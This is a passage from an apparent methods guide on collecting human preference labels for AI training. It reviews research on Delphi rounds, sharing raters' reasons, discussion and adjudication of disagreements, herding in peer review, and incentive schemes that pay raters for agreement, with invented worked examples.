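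Delphi's advantage over a meeting also seems to shrink when the meeting is well run. An earlier review by the same two authors, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. In one experiment, groups whose leaders had learned to direct a discussion did better than Delphi groups on a measure that multiplied the quality of a decision by how well members accepted it.

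### Delphi against a plain average

A rating operation that already has several separate labels for each item can average them with almost no extra work, so it needs to know whether a second round improves on that average. The evidence that it does is weaker than is usually claimed.

In Dalkey's experiments, a second round after feedback made the group's median more accurate on 89 of 220 questions, left it the same on 80 and made it less accurate on 51, almost a quarter of the total. Dalkey described the overall improvement as small.

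Rowe and Wright count 12 studies in which Delphi beat an average of separate judgments, two in which it did worse and two with no substantial difference. But only five of the 12 reported clear, statistically significant improvement, and two of those five may have analyzed the same data. In the other seven, the advantage was not significant or held only under certain conditions. In one of those seven, only the expert panels improved over the rounds. In one of the two unfavorable studies, the Delphi groups ended up less accurate than their first-round averages on seven of eight items. Rowe and Wright still recommend Delphi over simple averaging where feasible, but they acknowledge that the gain may not be worth the time and expense.

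When a second round does help, this may be because well-informed people keep their answers while others change theirs. Dalkey called the two groups "holdouts" and "swingers", and found that the holdouts' first answers were more accurate. Suppose the correct answer is 100, two holdouts say 100, and two swingers say 160 and 200. The average is 140. If each swinger moves halfway to that average, to 150 and 170, the new average is 130.

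The same process makes the average worse if the holdouts are stubborn and wrong. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright found that the less accurate participants changed their answers more, as the explanation requires. But the least confident people may change most, whatever they know, and the studies Rowe and Wright review disagree about this. *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) examines the roles of majority influence, expertise and confidence in these changes. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright (2011) warn that participants may read a colleague's confidence as a sign of status when it is no guide to expertise. An operation that records raters' confidence should therefore be cautious about showing it to other raters, even without names.

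### Nobody has isolated anonymity

None of the experiments that Rowe and Wright review changed only whether people knew each other's identities. In Dalkey's experiment with ten students, members of the discussion groups could see one another, but they also had to talk, follow a set agenda and try to agree on one answer. Any of these differences from a Delphi panel could have produced the difference between 13 and seven.

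The nominal group technique is perhaps the nearest comparison to Delphi. People judge privately, discuss their judgments face to face, and then judge privately again. Both methods average separate judgments, but in the nominal group technique people are not anonymous during the discussion. Of six comparisons between the two, two favored the nominal group technique, three found no notable difference and one favored Delphi. If hiding identities were what made Delphi work, one would expect it to do better than this, but spoken discussion may have benefits that make up for the loss of anonymity.

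Researchers have tested the other features more directly, with conflicting results. Dalkey asked one group the same questions again after 24 hours, without feedback, and the medians improved on nine questions and worsened on nine. When another group answered again after half an hour, four medians improved and seven worsened. This suggests that simply asking again achieves little. But two later studies found that people who only answered again did at least as well as people who received feedback.

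The conference trial at UAI is still the best test of hiding names, but it measured whose view prevailed rather than whose was right. A company that adopts Delphi because "anonymity makes groups more accurate" is relying on evidence about anonymity combined with Delphi's other features, mostly from people estimating numbers.

### Why a narrower spread proves little

Answers nearly always move closer together between rounds, which a coordinator could mistake for success. In Dalkey's first rounds, the group's median tended to be more accurate on questions where separate answers were close together. After feedback, close agreement was a less reliable sign of accuracy. For the same amount of spread, errors were larger in the second round than in the first, and Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much.

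If everyone moves halfway to the median, the spread is cut in half, but the median stays just as wrong as before because it changes only when someone crosses it.

Dalkey's participants mostly followed the median. How much they changed their answers depended much more on how far their first answer was from the median than on how far it was from the truth, though the truth had some effect. Many also moved exactly to the nearest quartile they were shown, as though it were a target. As with the medical referees, some people gave way more than others even when answers were anonymous. Women changed their answers more often than men who were equally far from the median, and more often than men who were equally accurate.

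In *Delphi Assessment*, also written for RAND, Sackman (1974) called the outcome "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He examined about 150 Delphi studies and objected to vague questions, loose definitions of an expert, and forecasts that nobody checked against events. He recommended that institutions stop using the conventional method until somebody had validated it. He acknowledged that he had suggested, but not proven, that most of the results were unreliable, and the later comparisons are more favorable to Delphi. His complaint about consensus has held up better. Bolger and Wright conclude that pressure toward agreement persists in anonymous panels and can make the result less accurate when a minority has a valid point.

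How often people change their answers is also a poor measure of success. In a forecasting experiment for *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (2023), Bolger, Rowe and colleagues varied the size of the group whose opinions participants saw. Group size affected how likely participants were to change their forecasts, but not how much their forecasts improved.

Most of this research involves numerical estimates. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* studies a task closer to preference labeling, in which participants chose among fixed answers, saw only a summary of the group's choices, and could then revise. Social influence was substantial even with such limited feedback. The questions had correct answers, though, unlike many preference questions.

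### Feeding back a median or a reason

Raters who see other people's reasons as well as the median can learn why others disagree with them. In their 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright compared second rounds in which participants received no feedback, means and medians, or other people's reasons without any averages. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least often but improved the most, because their changes tended to be in the right direction. The other two groups made larger changes, but these didn't tend to make their forecasts more accurate. In 1974, Roger Best had found that reasons and averages together could produce more accurate judgments than averages alone.

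Dalkey, by contrast, found that sharing reasons made a group no more accurate than one that received only statistics. He asked people whose answers fell outside the middle half to explain them, and passed edited summaries to the group. In his experiment with ten students, answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse in later rounds, when the students also saw reasons. He had no control group, so the experiment can't show whether the reasons caused the decline.

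These findings may differ because the reasons differed in content. Someone guessing the number of telephones in Africa can offer only another guess, about wealth or population, as a reason. Dalkey noted that his participants exchanged opinions and never received hard information, which he thought might work differently. A rater who says that an answer has misquoted a source gives her colleagues something they can look up, while one who says that it "flows better" gives them another opinion. It seems sensible to expect much more from reasons that can be checked, though nobody has tested this on preference labels.

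Rowe and Wright recommend giving participants the median as well as everyone's reasons. Leaving the median out is probably safer for raters. Neither their 1996 experiment nor Best's compared reasons alone with reasons plus a median, and a visible majority could discourage people from checking a minority's objection. As a compromise, Dalkey suggested telling people how their answers ranked within the group without giving them the median to aim at, but on a five-point scale this would give them nearly the same information.

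Bolger and Wright warn of the opposite danger: people usually give too much weight to their own opinion and too little to other people's, so they may ignore a written reason. They recommend finding ways to make participants consider each reason properly. A rating tool could, for example, ask the rater whether she checked the claim and what she found.

### An invented example with five raters

Suppose a user in the mountains asks how to cook pasta, and five raters compare two answers on a scale from +2 (A is much better) to −2 (B is much better). Water boils at a lower temperature at altitude, so the pasta needs longer, as answer B says. Answer A is friendlier and better organized, but it says that water boils at a higher temperature there and the pasta needs less time. Only the fifth rater notices the error.

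The first labels are +2, +1, +1, 0 and −2. In one version of the second round, the raters see only that the median is +1. In the other, they see only an anonymous note saying that A has the effect of altitude backwards and linking to a table of boiling points. The revised labels below are invented too, but they follow the pattern in the experiments.

| | First label | Revised after the median | Revised after the reason |
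|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Rater 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Rater 4 | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Rater 5, who found the error | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Median | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Mean | +0.4 | +1.0 | −1.2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.36 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

After seeing the median, the fifth rater wonders whether she gave one mistake too much weight, and the fourth, who was undecided, picks a side. The other three learn nothing. The labels now favor the wrong answer more strongly. After seeing the reason, four raters check the table and move toward B, although the first still likes A's tone enough to call it a tie.

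The spread falls by roughly half in both cases, so a manager who looked only at agreement would think the two methods had worked about equally well. A deeper weakness of the median is that it would have been +1 whether the fifth rater was right about boiling points or had them backwards, so her colleagues can't tell from it which is true. They can check a reason, and if she is wrong, one of them can write a correction.

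If the fifth rater had only disliked A's tone, there would be no fact to look up. Her label would be a legitimate minority preference, and the operation should keep it unchanged.

### A procedure for preference labels

The following version keeps Delphi's separate rounds but replaces the usual median with reasons.

1. Several raters judge the pair separately on a scale that includes strength. Each writes a short reason, marks whether it contains a claim that someone could check, and gives the evidence if she has any. The tool locks these first labels.
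2. The operation selects items by a rule it has fixed in advance, for example any pair on which raters prefer different answers and at least one reason contains a checkable claim. It adds a small random sample of other items, because raters may all have missed the same error.
3. A coordinator who did not rate the item, and who doesn't manage the raters, collects the reasons. She merges duplicates without saying how many people gave each one, removes clues to who wrote them, and keeps the factual content. She includes everyone's reasons, not just the dissenters'.
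4. Each rater sees both answers again, her own first label, and the reasons in random order. She doesn't see names, job titles, the median or a count of votes.
5. She says which claims she checked and what she found, then keeps her label or revises it. If she revises it, she records which reason persuaded her, or that she changed her mind on rereading. She can also add a new reason or correct someone else's.
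6. The tool stores the revised labels beside the first ones. The operation combines them without asking anyone to agree to the result.

The coordinator has a lot of power in this procedure. If she shortens "A reverses the effect of altitude, see table" to "A may contain an inaccuracy", she removes the specific error and the reference to the table, which could have changed people's minds. Her summaries need the same spot checks as notes that software has rewritten.

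Khodyakov reports that Delphi participants often want to know something about one another to put the answers in context. ExpertLens, an online system he helped develop at RAND, typically shows them whether a comment came from, say, a clinician or a researcher, but not who wrote it. Showing raters' backgrounds would add nothing in the pasta example, since anyone can read the table.

This procedure suits factual checks, and it suits policy questions if the reasons cite a clause in the guidelines. It does not suit surveys of a community's views, which need only the first labels. Dalkey's experiments dealt only with facts. He proposed convergence after feedback as a partial test of whether value judgments can be "correct", but it is a poor test because answers can also converge on a mistake.

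### When to stop

Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) report in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* that panels usually end when answers are stable, when participants reach consensus, or after a set number of rounds. Consensus is the worst of these rules for a rating operation because it gives the coordinator a reason to keep asking until the last dissenter gives in. Stability is better because answers can be stable while people still disagree. Rowe and Wright consider it a mistake to add rounds in the hope of forcing agreement on people who have good reasons to differ. But Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007), in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, observe that researchers often choose their stopping criteria subjectively, so the operation should write down its rule before it sees any labels.

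Rowe and Wright suggest that three rounds are generally enough. In one study they review, quality rose until the fourth round, and in another, accuracy peaked in the third and then fell. Raters probably need fewer, since a preference scale leaves little room for small revisions.

A reasonable rule would be to stop after the revised label unless a rater has added a checkable claim that the others haven't seen. In that case, the operation runs one more round for that item and then stops, even if the raters still disagree. In the pasta example, this would let the fifth rater see a correction if she had misremembered the physics. The operation should also track how often the extra round changes which answer a rater prefers. If that happens for fewer than, say, one label in fifty, the round is probably not worth keeping.

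### When a second round is worth its cost

Suppose a first label takes four minutes, so five raters spend 20 minutes on an item. If each spends another minute and a half on the second round, and the coordinator needs two and a half minutes to prepare the reasons, the round adds ten minutes. This would raise labor costs by half if done for every item, or by about 6% if done for one item in eight. Raters also have to wait until everyone has finished, and by then they may have forgotten the item.

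The operation could spend those ten minutes on two more first labels instead. Which is better depends on why the raters disagree. Suppose an answer contains an error that each rater has a 20% chance of noticing, independently of the others, and that everyone who misses it prefers the wrong answer. The probability that a majority notices is 5.8% with five raters and 3.3% with seven. Adding raters makes the vote worse here because most of them will miss the error.

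The probability that at least one of the five notices the error is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If that person writes down what she found and her colleagues check it, the second round can correct the label in all of those cases. Real raters will sometimes leave the error out of their notes or ignore what a colleague wrote. But even if the process works in only half of those cases, it corrects about a third of these labels, several times as many as voting does.

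When no rater knows something the others don't, collecting more first labels is more useful than running a second round. If five raters have read the same two emails and disagree only because the choice is close, labels from more raters will give a better estimate of what people prefer, whereas a second round will mostly make the original five agree. A second round is therefore most useful for items where one rater can point out something the others missed and a wrong label would do real damage, such as those in a test set that the company will use for years. For other items, averaging five separate labels is usually enough.

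## Discussing and adjudicating the disagreements that remain

Some raters still disagree after an anonymous second round, and many operations never run one. Someone then has to choose between letting the raters talk, leaving both labels as they are, and adjudication, in which one person, usually a senior colleague, decides the final label. Whether adjudication helps depends on why the raters disagree, which no one can tell from the labels alone.

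### Why two raters disagree

Suppose two raters compare two toasts for a colleague's retirement party and disagree about the one that jokes about her age. One rater may have clicked the wrong button. The guidelines may forbid "demeaning" jokes about age without explaining whether affectionate teasing counts. The joke may be a pun in Portuguese that only one rater understands. Or both raters may understand the joke, but only one finds it unkind.

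| Cause | Typical sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The rater corrects her label when she sees the item again, alone | Let her correct it |
| Unclear instructions | Raters cite different readings of the same rule | Ask the policy's owner, fix the rule, relabel similar items |
| Missing expertise | One reason contains a claim that the other rater can't judge | Let them discuss it, or ask an expert |
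| Difference of value | Both understand the answers and still stand by their reasons | Keep both labels |

It makes sense to check for slips first, because that takes seconds and nobody needs to see a colleague's label. Unclear instructions matter beyond the item in dispute, since the same gap will cause trouble again. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) point out in *Revolt* that screening workers and looking for poor work don't fix unclear instructions, and can lead a company to reject honest work.

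A few recent projects sort their disagreements by cause. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which covers errors in medical answers, uses adjudication partly to find out whether an annotator often misses information, labels it incorrectly or disagrees with others. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a test set for AI tutors, a senior researcher examined 57 items whose labels conflicted between two stages of the work. The researcher removed 21 because the question was faulty and kept 36 but flagged them as ambiguous.

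Most projects seem to do less. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or checking. Most projects that settled disagreements used majority vote, which gives a misclick the same weight as a moral objection.

### When talking helps

Ho and Yin (2018), in *Working in Pairs*, tested discussion between paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk with three tasks. Workers told Siberian huskies from malamutes in photographs, read license plates, or transcribed audio clips of about five seconds. In the discussion condition, each worker first answered alone. The two partners then saw each other's answers, chatted for up to two minutes and submitted final answers separately. A correct final answer earned a 10-cent bonus, so partners had no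 financial reason to agree on a wrong one.

| Task | Workers | Were final answers better than those of people working alone? | Average time on the solo answer, without and with a discussion to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photographs | 388 | Yes (p = 0.0002) | 16 and 21 seconds |
| License plates | 382 | Yes (p = 0.005) | 24 and 26 seconds |
| Audio clips | 250 | Yes (p < 0.0001) | 56 and 60 seconds |

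The size of the gain is clearest for the dog photographs. For about 20% of the photographs, most people working alone chose the wrong breed, so a majority vote was wrong however many workers took part. With discussion, the majority was wrong on about 10%.

Part of the gain could have come from people trying harder because a partner would see their answer. They did spend longer on the dog photographs, but before the chat their answers were significantly better than the control group's only for audio. In all three tasks, workers' answers improved between the start and the end of the chat, so most of the gain seems to have come from the conversation itself. In one log, a worker who had chosen malamute because of the dog's broad face heard that the ears suggested a husky, and replied, "I suppose they do favor husky". The worker may have been persuaded or just polite, and the log doesn't show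 which. Still, these were online strangers with no obvious rank, and on average the changes made their answers more accurate.

On the next two tasks, which they did alone, workers who had discussed earlier tasks did no better than workers who hadn't. Ho and Yin ran a further experiment in which people analyzed the nutrition in meals. Later solo work improved only if the new tasks involved related concepts and an expert had given feedback after the discussion, and the improvement probably came from the feedback. So a company that wants better raters should explain the right answers to them rather than rely on discussion alone.

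Tang, Ho and Yin (2019) also consider the drawbacks of discussion in *Leveraging peer communication to enhance crowdsourcing*, a later paper on the same method. Discussion costs more and makes the partners' labels more correlated, so their system decides during the work whether discussion is worth paying for.

Other systems have workers exchange arguments in a more structured way. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues addressed questions that most workers get wrong, where voting fails. Workers had to justify their answers, and others reconsidered theirs after reading an argument for a different answer. Chen, Bragg and Chilton's system, Cicero, replaced this single exchange with a live conversation of several turns. On a task about which facts a sentence supports, Cicero raised workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier argument systems. On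 a word-association game with many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

Revolt uses disagreement to find gaps in the instructions. Workers vote, explain their votes, and then sort the contested items into categories, so that the person who needs the labels can decide afterwards where each category belongs. This suits the retirement toast, because the company can rule once on "affectionate jokes about age" instead of adjudicating every toast. The method costs more than ordinary labeling at first, but Chang and colleagues found that it was more accurate and cheaper when workers saw one another's explanations than when they didn't.

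Nearly all these experiments used questions with a correct answer. Two raters who disagree about whether a joke is unkind cannot point to anything comparable to a dog's ears. Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) criticize earlier work for assuming from the start that every disagreement can be resolved.

### Panels that agree with themselves

Research on grant funding is much less encouraging. For *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced referees for the US National Institutes of Health and formed four panels, which drew on the same pool of 25 real applications. In each panel, three referees independently scored each application from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications, and the referees gave final scores.

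The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works on the same scale as kappa. Agreement within panels rose from 0.09 before discussion to 0.55 afterwards, but agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to 0.10, or to −0.05 counting the scores of all panel members. Each panel became more certain of its verdict, but the verdict depended more on which panel an applicant got.

These figures may exaggerate the fall, because the panels discussed only their stronger applications, and agreement is harder when applications are similar in quality. A fairer test uses the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed. The average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores on these grew from 0.71 points before the meetings to 1.31 after them (p = 0.051). All four panels discussed one application, for example, and their average scores for it ranged from 2.7 to 3.3 beforehand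 and from 2.7 to 4.3 afterward.

The panels ended up further apart than their average first scores had been, so discussion must have pulled some of them away from those averages in different directions. Pier and colleagues point to 71 moments when referees explained or challenged a score, such as the remark that became the paper's title. In these exchanges, each panel worked out its own idea of what a 2 or a 4 means. The procedure also encouraged conformity. The three referees announced their final scores aloud, and anyone else who wanted to score outside that range was expected to tell the room.

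Two teams of raters in separate chat rooms could come to use "much better" differently, and agreement within each team would still look excellent. The company would notice the difference only if it gave both teams some of the same items.

Other studies found no benefit from discussion, though not all found harm. Pier and colleagues describe a Finnish experiment by Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues, who randomly assigned 30 referees to two panels that judged the same 65 applications. Discussion did not make the scores more reliable. Obrecht, Tibelius and D'Aloisio (2007), in *Examining the value added by committee discussion in the review of applications*, concluded that meetings about research fellowships made decisions no fairer or more effective than using the scores collected beforehand. In a study of hospital care by Timothy Hofer and colleagues (2000), discussion increased agreement within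 pairs but not between them. Rastogi and colleagues summarize the grant experiments as showing that panels agree with each other less after discussion than individuals do before it. That fits the four American panels, but in the Finnish experiment agreement only failed to improve.

Reviewers sometimes have little disagreement to resolve through discussion. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among referees of European research grants both before and after their consensus meetings, perhaps partly because so many of the proposals were strong.

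Another argument for meetings is that expecting one may make raters more careful, whatever people say in it. *Meetings that matter* (Oxley, 2025) finds that referees who expect a panel discussion review applications more systematically, because their reputation is at stake. The extra seconds that workers spent on the dog photographs suggest a similar effect. But a rater who worries about her reputation may also guess what the team lead would choose.

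Like written reasons in a Delphi round, discussion probably helps when someone can point to evidence, and otherwise mostly produces agreement within the group. The pun in Portuguese is therefore worth discussing. If the raters disagree only about tone, the company will probably learn more about the raters than about the answers from their discussion.

### Who speaks first and who ranks highest

A common worry about meetings is that everyone follows the first speaker. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested this at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They took 1,544 borderline papers whose referees disagreed. For about half, chosen at random, they asked the most favorable referee to open the discussion and later asked the least favorable one to join. For the rest, they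 reversed the order.

The requests worked fairly well, in that the referees who opened the discussions had given an average first score of 4.03 out of 6 in one group and 2.76 in the other. The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second, whereas it should have accepted more from the first group if people followed the first speaker. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 8 percentage points lower for the first group to 1 point higher, so any herding of this kind was probably small.

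The trial doesn't show that referees ignore rank, because the researchers varied the opinion of the person who spoke first, not her seniority. If every referee had deferred to the most senior person in the discussion, her opinion would have prevailed whether she spoke first or last, and the two groups would have had the same acceptance rate. The fact that average scores barely moved in either group doesn't rule out deference either, because professors who pulled some papers' scores up would offset those who pulled others down.

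Referees at ICML had also written their own reviews and could read everyone else's before the discussion began, so they learned little from hearing the first speaker's position. A team lead who opens a meeting before anyone has recorded a label is better placed to influence the group, as is someone who chooses to speak first. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Suzanne Weisband in which people who volunteered the first proposal influenced their groups much more than people picked at random to make it, although the groups knew about the random choice. The trial at UAI, which did vary whether referees knew one another's names, found a modest shift toward senior referees when names were known.

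Following a high-ranking colleague can improve a group's decisions. Makany and Zinovyeva (2026) studied academic promotions in Italy, where the system assigns evaluators to committees at random. Committees with better-published members chose candidates who later received more citations and advanced faster. The better-published evaluators made their colleagues work harder and judge candidates more by research impact. This is good evidence that prominent people can raise a committee's standards. But citations measure roughly what those evaluators cared about, so the result doesn't show whether the committees overlooked good teachers. A lead who values thoroughness might likewise make her team of raters more careful but also less willing to reward a short answer.

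### What an adjudicator adds

In a typical arrangement, such as the one for *SafeTutors*, two people discuss their disagreement, and a senior person decides if they can't resolve it. Simple arithmetic shows how much this can achieve on a factual question with two possible answers. Two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time, as in the earlier three-rater example, are both right on 49% of items, both wrong on 9% and split on 42%. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so everything depends on the adjudicator's accuracy, *s*:

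accuracy of the final labels = 0.49 + 0.42 × s

Suppose two raters judge independently, each is right 70% of the time, and an adjudicator settles their disagreements. If the adjudicator is also right 70% of the time, the final labels are 78.4% accurate, the same as a majority vote of three such raters. An adjudicator who is right 90% of the time raises accuracy to 86.8%. The title of adjudicator adds nothing beyond a third vote unless the person holding it knows more than the raters. If the question has no correct answer, this calculation doesn't apply, and a ruling only makes an even split look settled.

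The adjudicator in this example never sees the 9% of items on which both raters are wrong. *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), a dataset of 1,000 Arabic posts related to anxiety, suggests that such items can be common. Two annotators labelled each post and agreed on 511. One author then reviewed every post and proposed a final label, which a second author checked. They changed 120 of the agreed labels, or 23.5%. On the 489 disagreements, they sided with one annotator 245 times and the other 164 times, and chose a label neither had given 80 times.

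Those numbers could mean that the reviewers knew the guidelines much better than the annotators, or that the reviewers had their own opinions about borderline posts. The project recorded no reasons for its decisions on the 489 disagreements, so *Beyond the Keyword* can analyze how those labels changed but not why. The second reviewer also saw the first one's proposal before deciding, which the paper acknowledges may have influenced the result. A sentence of explanation for each decision would have made it much easier to tell the two possibilities apart.

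### Raters who expect to be overruled

Raters who know who will settle their disagreements can save everyone time by guessing that person's decision. Suppose a lead always prefers the longer of two answers, and two raters, judging independently, would each prefer the shorter one in 40 of 100 pairs. They disagree on 48 pairs, and the lead picks the longer answer in all of them. Both raters choose the shorter answer in another 16 pairs, which the lead never sees. The final labels favor the longer answer in the remaining 84 pairs.

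Now suppose each rater gets tired of being overruled and switches half of her votes for shorter answers to longer ones. The raters disagree on only 32 pairs and agree on the shorter answer in 4, and the final labels favor the longer answer 96 times. Agreement between the raters has risen from 52% to 68%, and the lead has a third fewer disputes to settle. The manager will probably be pleased with these figures, although the labels now reflect little except the lead's preferences.

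Interviews at annotation firms, including one with a quality analyst who tried to imagine what a client would value, make this behavior plausible but don't show how common it is. Raters can learn a reference quickly. During training for *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group conversations about chess puzzles, 12 selected candidates each labeled 34 messages, then saw the reference labels and revised their own. The share of messages on which all three of a candidate's labels matched the reference rose from 35% to 84%. The paper warns against counting the 84% as independent agreement, because it measures how candidates responded to the reference.

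It is fine for raters to learn the reference answers in policy work, and surveys of raters' own views need no adjudicator. For tasks between these two, a few precautions help. The adjudicator can record her own label before she sees the raters' labels, then read their reasons with the names removed. She can give a reason for each ruling, so that raters learn a rule instead of her taste. She can also return an item as "unresolved". The company can promise to count a ruling against a rater only if the rater made a slip or broke a rule.

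### A second look at one's own reasons

Raters can sometimes tell mistakes from legitimate differences themselves, without an adjudicator. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked them to do so in *VARIERR NLI*. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false, or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each.

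At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error only if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation. If at least one of them still accepted theirs, the label counted as legitimate, even if the other annotators preferred a different one.

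One example paired a statement that newspaper inserts might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" with a claim that they could cost as much as $5. One annotator had marked the claim as true, apparently after reading cents as dollars, and rejected that label on the second look. Another had marked it as false because the text mentions cents, and also withdrew the label, although two of the three colleagues found the explanation acceptable.

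If each label is counted once per item, 749 of 878 survived. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50, although part of that rise is arithmetic, as it was for HelpSteer2. The annotators had found errors of their own in 188 of the 500 items, but the items still kept an average of 1.5 labels each, so a good deal of the disagreement was not error. When the researchers instead kept a label only if at least two of the other three annotators approved of its explanation, alpha rose to 0.69 and only 642 labels survived. Some of the extra labels that peers removed may have been sensible minority readings, so the higher alpha does not by itself make this the better filter.

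The method can't completely rule out deference. Annotators judged their own explanations alongside everyone else's, so the person who withdrew "false" may have spotted a flaw in the reasoning or may have noticed that colleagues saw it differently. A rating tool could help distinguish these possibilities by first showing a rater only her own reason, then adding her colleagues' reasons once she has answered. If she drops a label at the first step, she has probably found a mistake, but a change at the second step could mean that she either learned something or deferred.

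Explanations also take time. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. A company would presumably use the method only for contested items, and wait days instead of a month. A preference is also harder to invalidate than a claim about two sentences. "I prefer the toast without the joke because the joke is unkind" will remain valid however many times it is reviewed, so the rater's label should be kept.

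### A record for every judgment

An operation that uses discussion and adjudication should keep three more records beside the locked first label and the revised label.

| Record | Contents | When the tool saves it |
|---|---|---|
| First label | Choice, strength, confidence and a short reason | Before the rater sees anyone else's view |
| Second look | Whether she still accepts her own reason | Before she sees colleagues' reasons |
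| Revised label | New choice, what she had seen, and what changed her mind | After an exchange of reasons or a discussion |
| Adjudicator's own label | Her choice and reason | Before she sees the raters' labels |
| Decision | A final label or "unresolved", the cause of the disagreement, and the rule or evidence behind the ruling | After she has read everything |

Most contested items need only some of these steps. A disagreement caused by a slip ends at the second look. If the raters differ in their values, the item is marked "unresolved" right away and keeps both first labels. If the disagreement is about policy, someone should also change the guideline after the decision, or the adjudicator will keep settling the same dispute.

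*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), which describes a dataset of comments about the July uprising in Bangladesh, comes close to this arrangement. Two annotators labeled each comment independently, a senior validator reviewed their disagreements, and a small panel handled the difficult cases. For every adjudicated comment, the team recorded both initial labels, the annotators' confidence, the validator's decision and the final label. The paper doesn't list written reasons among these records, so a later analyst could see how often the validator overruled a confident annotator but not why.

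Other recent datasets preserve different parts of the annotation history. *Enhancing Structured Meaning Representations with Aspect Classification* (2026) sent disputed items to a third annotator, and then to others if that person disagreed with both original labels, for up to five rounds. It keeps every intermediate label. *Swiss4Arg* (2026) settled most differences among twelve annotators by majority vote, left 107 ties to an adjudicator, and released all the original annotations with the final ones.

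Some teams remove items they can't settle. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), a test set about financial misinformation, excludes items that remain ambiguous after expert review and publishes them separately as hard cases. That is reasonable for a test that needs clear answers. But a company that did the same with preference labels would train its reward model only on questions where people agreed or a senior person had made them agree. The model would have no examples of answers that divide people.

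## Scoring raters and testing for influence

Companies use agreement among raters to judge the raters as well as their labels. Scale AI, for example, removed people from HelpSteer2 if they agreed with others too rarely. A rater who wants to stay on such a project has a reason to choose the answer she expects her colleagues to choose, even if she never sees their labels.

### Paying for the expected answer

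The simplest scheme pays a rater a bonus whenever their label matches that of another randomly chosen rater. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment by Huang and Fu in which workers counted the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for matching a random peer improved accuracy more than a bonus for matching the known answer.

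Raters who earn a bonus for matching a stranger's count of nouns have little idea what number the stranger will give, so the best way to match is to count carefully. When one answer is more common than the others, raters can try to match by giving that answer instead. In the ESP game, where players scored points by giving an image the same label as a partner, entering very common words was a good strategy, so the game's designers stopped awarding points for those words.

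Suppose a rater prefers the shorter of two answers but expects 70% of her colleagues to prefer the longer one. If she is paid ten cents for matching a colleague's label, she can expect to earn three cents on average by labeling honestly and seven by choosing the longer answer. If her colleagues reason the same way, the longer answer becomes an even safer choice. When raters need a quality reviewer's approval to keep working, they have only one person's taste to learn, and they can lose much more than a few cents.

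### When honest comparisons pay best

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers the best defense of paying raters for agreement on preference labels. In its scheme, a rater gains a point for each pair of outputs that she and a colleague rank in the same order, and loses a point for each pair they rank in opposite orders. Four outputs make six pairs, so if the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent outputs, she scores 5 − 1 = 4.

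They prove that an honest ranking pays best if colleagues are honest too and two main conditions hold. The first is that no output is more likely to be good than another before anyone reads them. The second is that each rater is more likely to see any two outputs in their true order than in reverse. Suppose two answers are equally likely to be the better one, and each rater recognizes the better one 70% of the time. If a rater prefers A, the probability that an honest colleague also prefers A is 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, so she should say A.

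Honesty also gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any particular score, which matters if she needs a minimum score to be rehired.

The first condition fails if raters can recognize the kind of answer that usually wins. Keep the 70% accuracy, but suppose everyone knows that the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs. For a rater who judges the shorter answer better, the probability that the longer one really is better is

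0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

An honest colleague will choose the longer answer with probability 55%, so the rater earns more by choosing it too. That may be sensible, since she is probably wrong about this pair, but the company was paying for her own reading of it and already knew that longer answers usually win. A rater who simply likes short answers, and knows that her colleagues don't, has even more reason to hide her preference.

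Raters could also coordinate, for instance by always choosing the first answer, which would give everyone the maximum score. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each rater, so that the first answer isn't the same for everyone. Shuffling doesn't hide which answer is longer, though, and rephrasing may change the qualities raters are supposed to compare.

### A shared prejudice looks like the truth

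Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Crowd & Prejudice*, study scoring methods that try to identify well-informed workers by comparing workers' labels. They assume that the workers want to look well informed and all know of some prejudice unrelated to the right answer. They prove that no method of this kind can always detect bias from that prejudice using the labels alone.

Suppose one team judges every item on its merits, and another follows a prejudice that happens to produce the same pattern of labels. A method that uses only labels must give the same result for both teams, so it either approves the prejudiced raters or rejects the honest ones.

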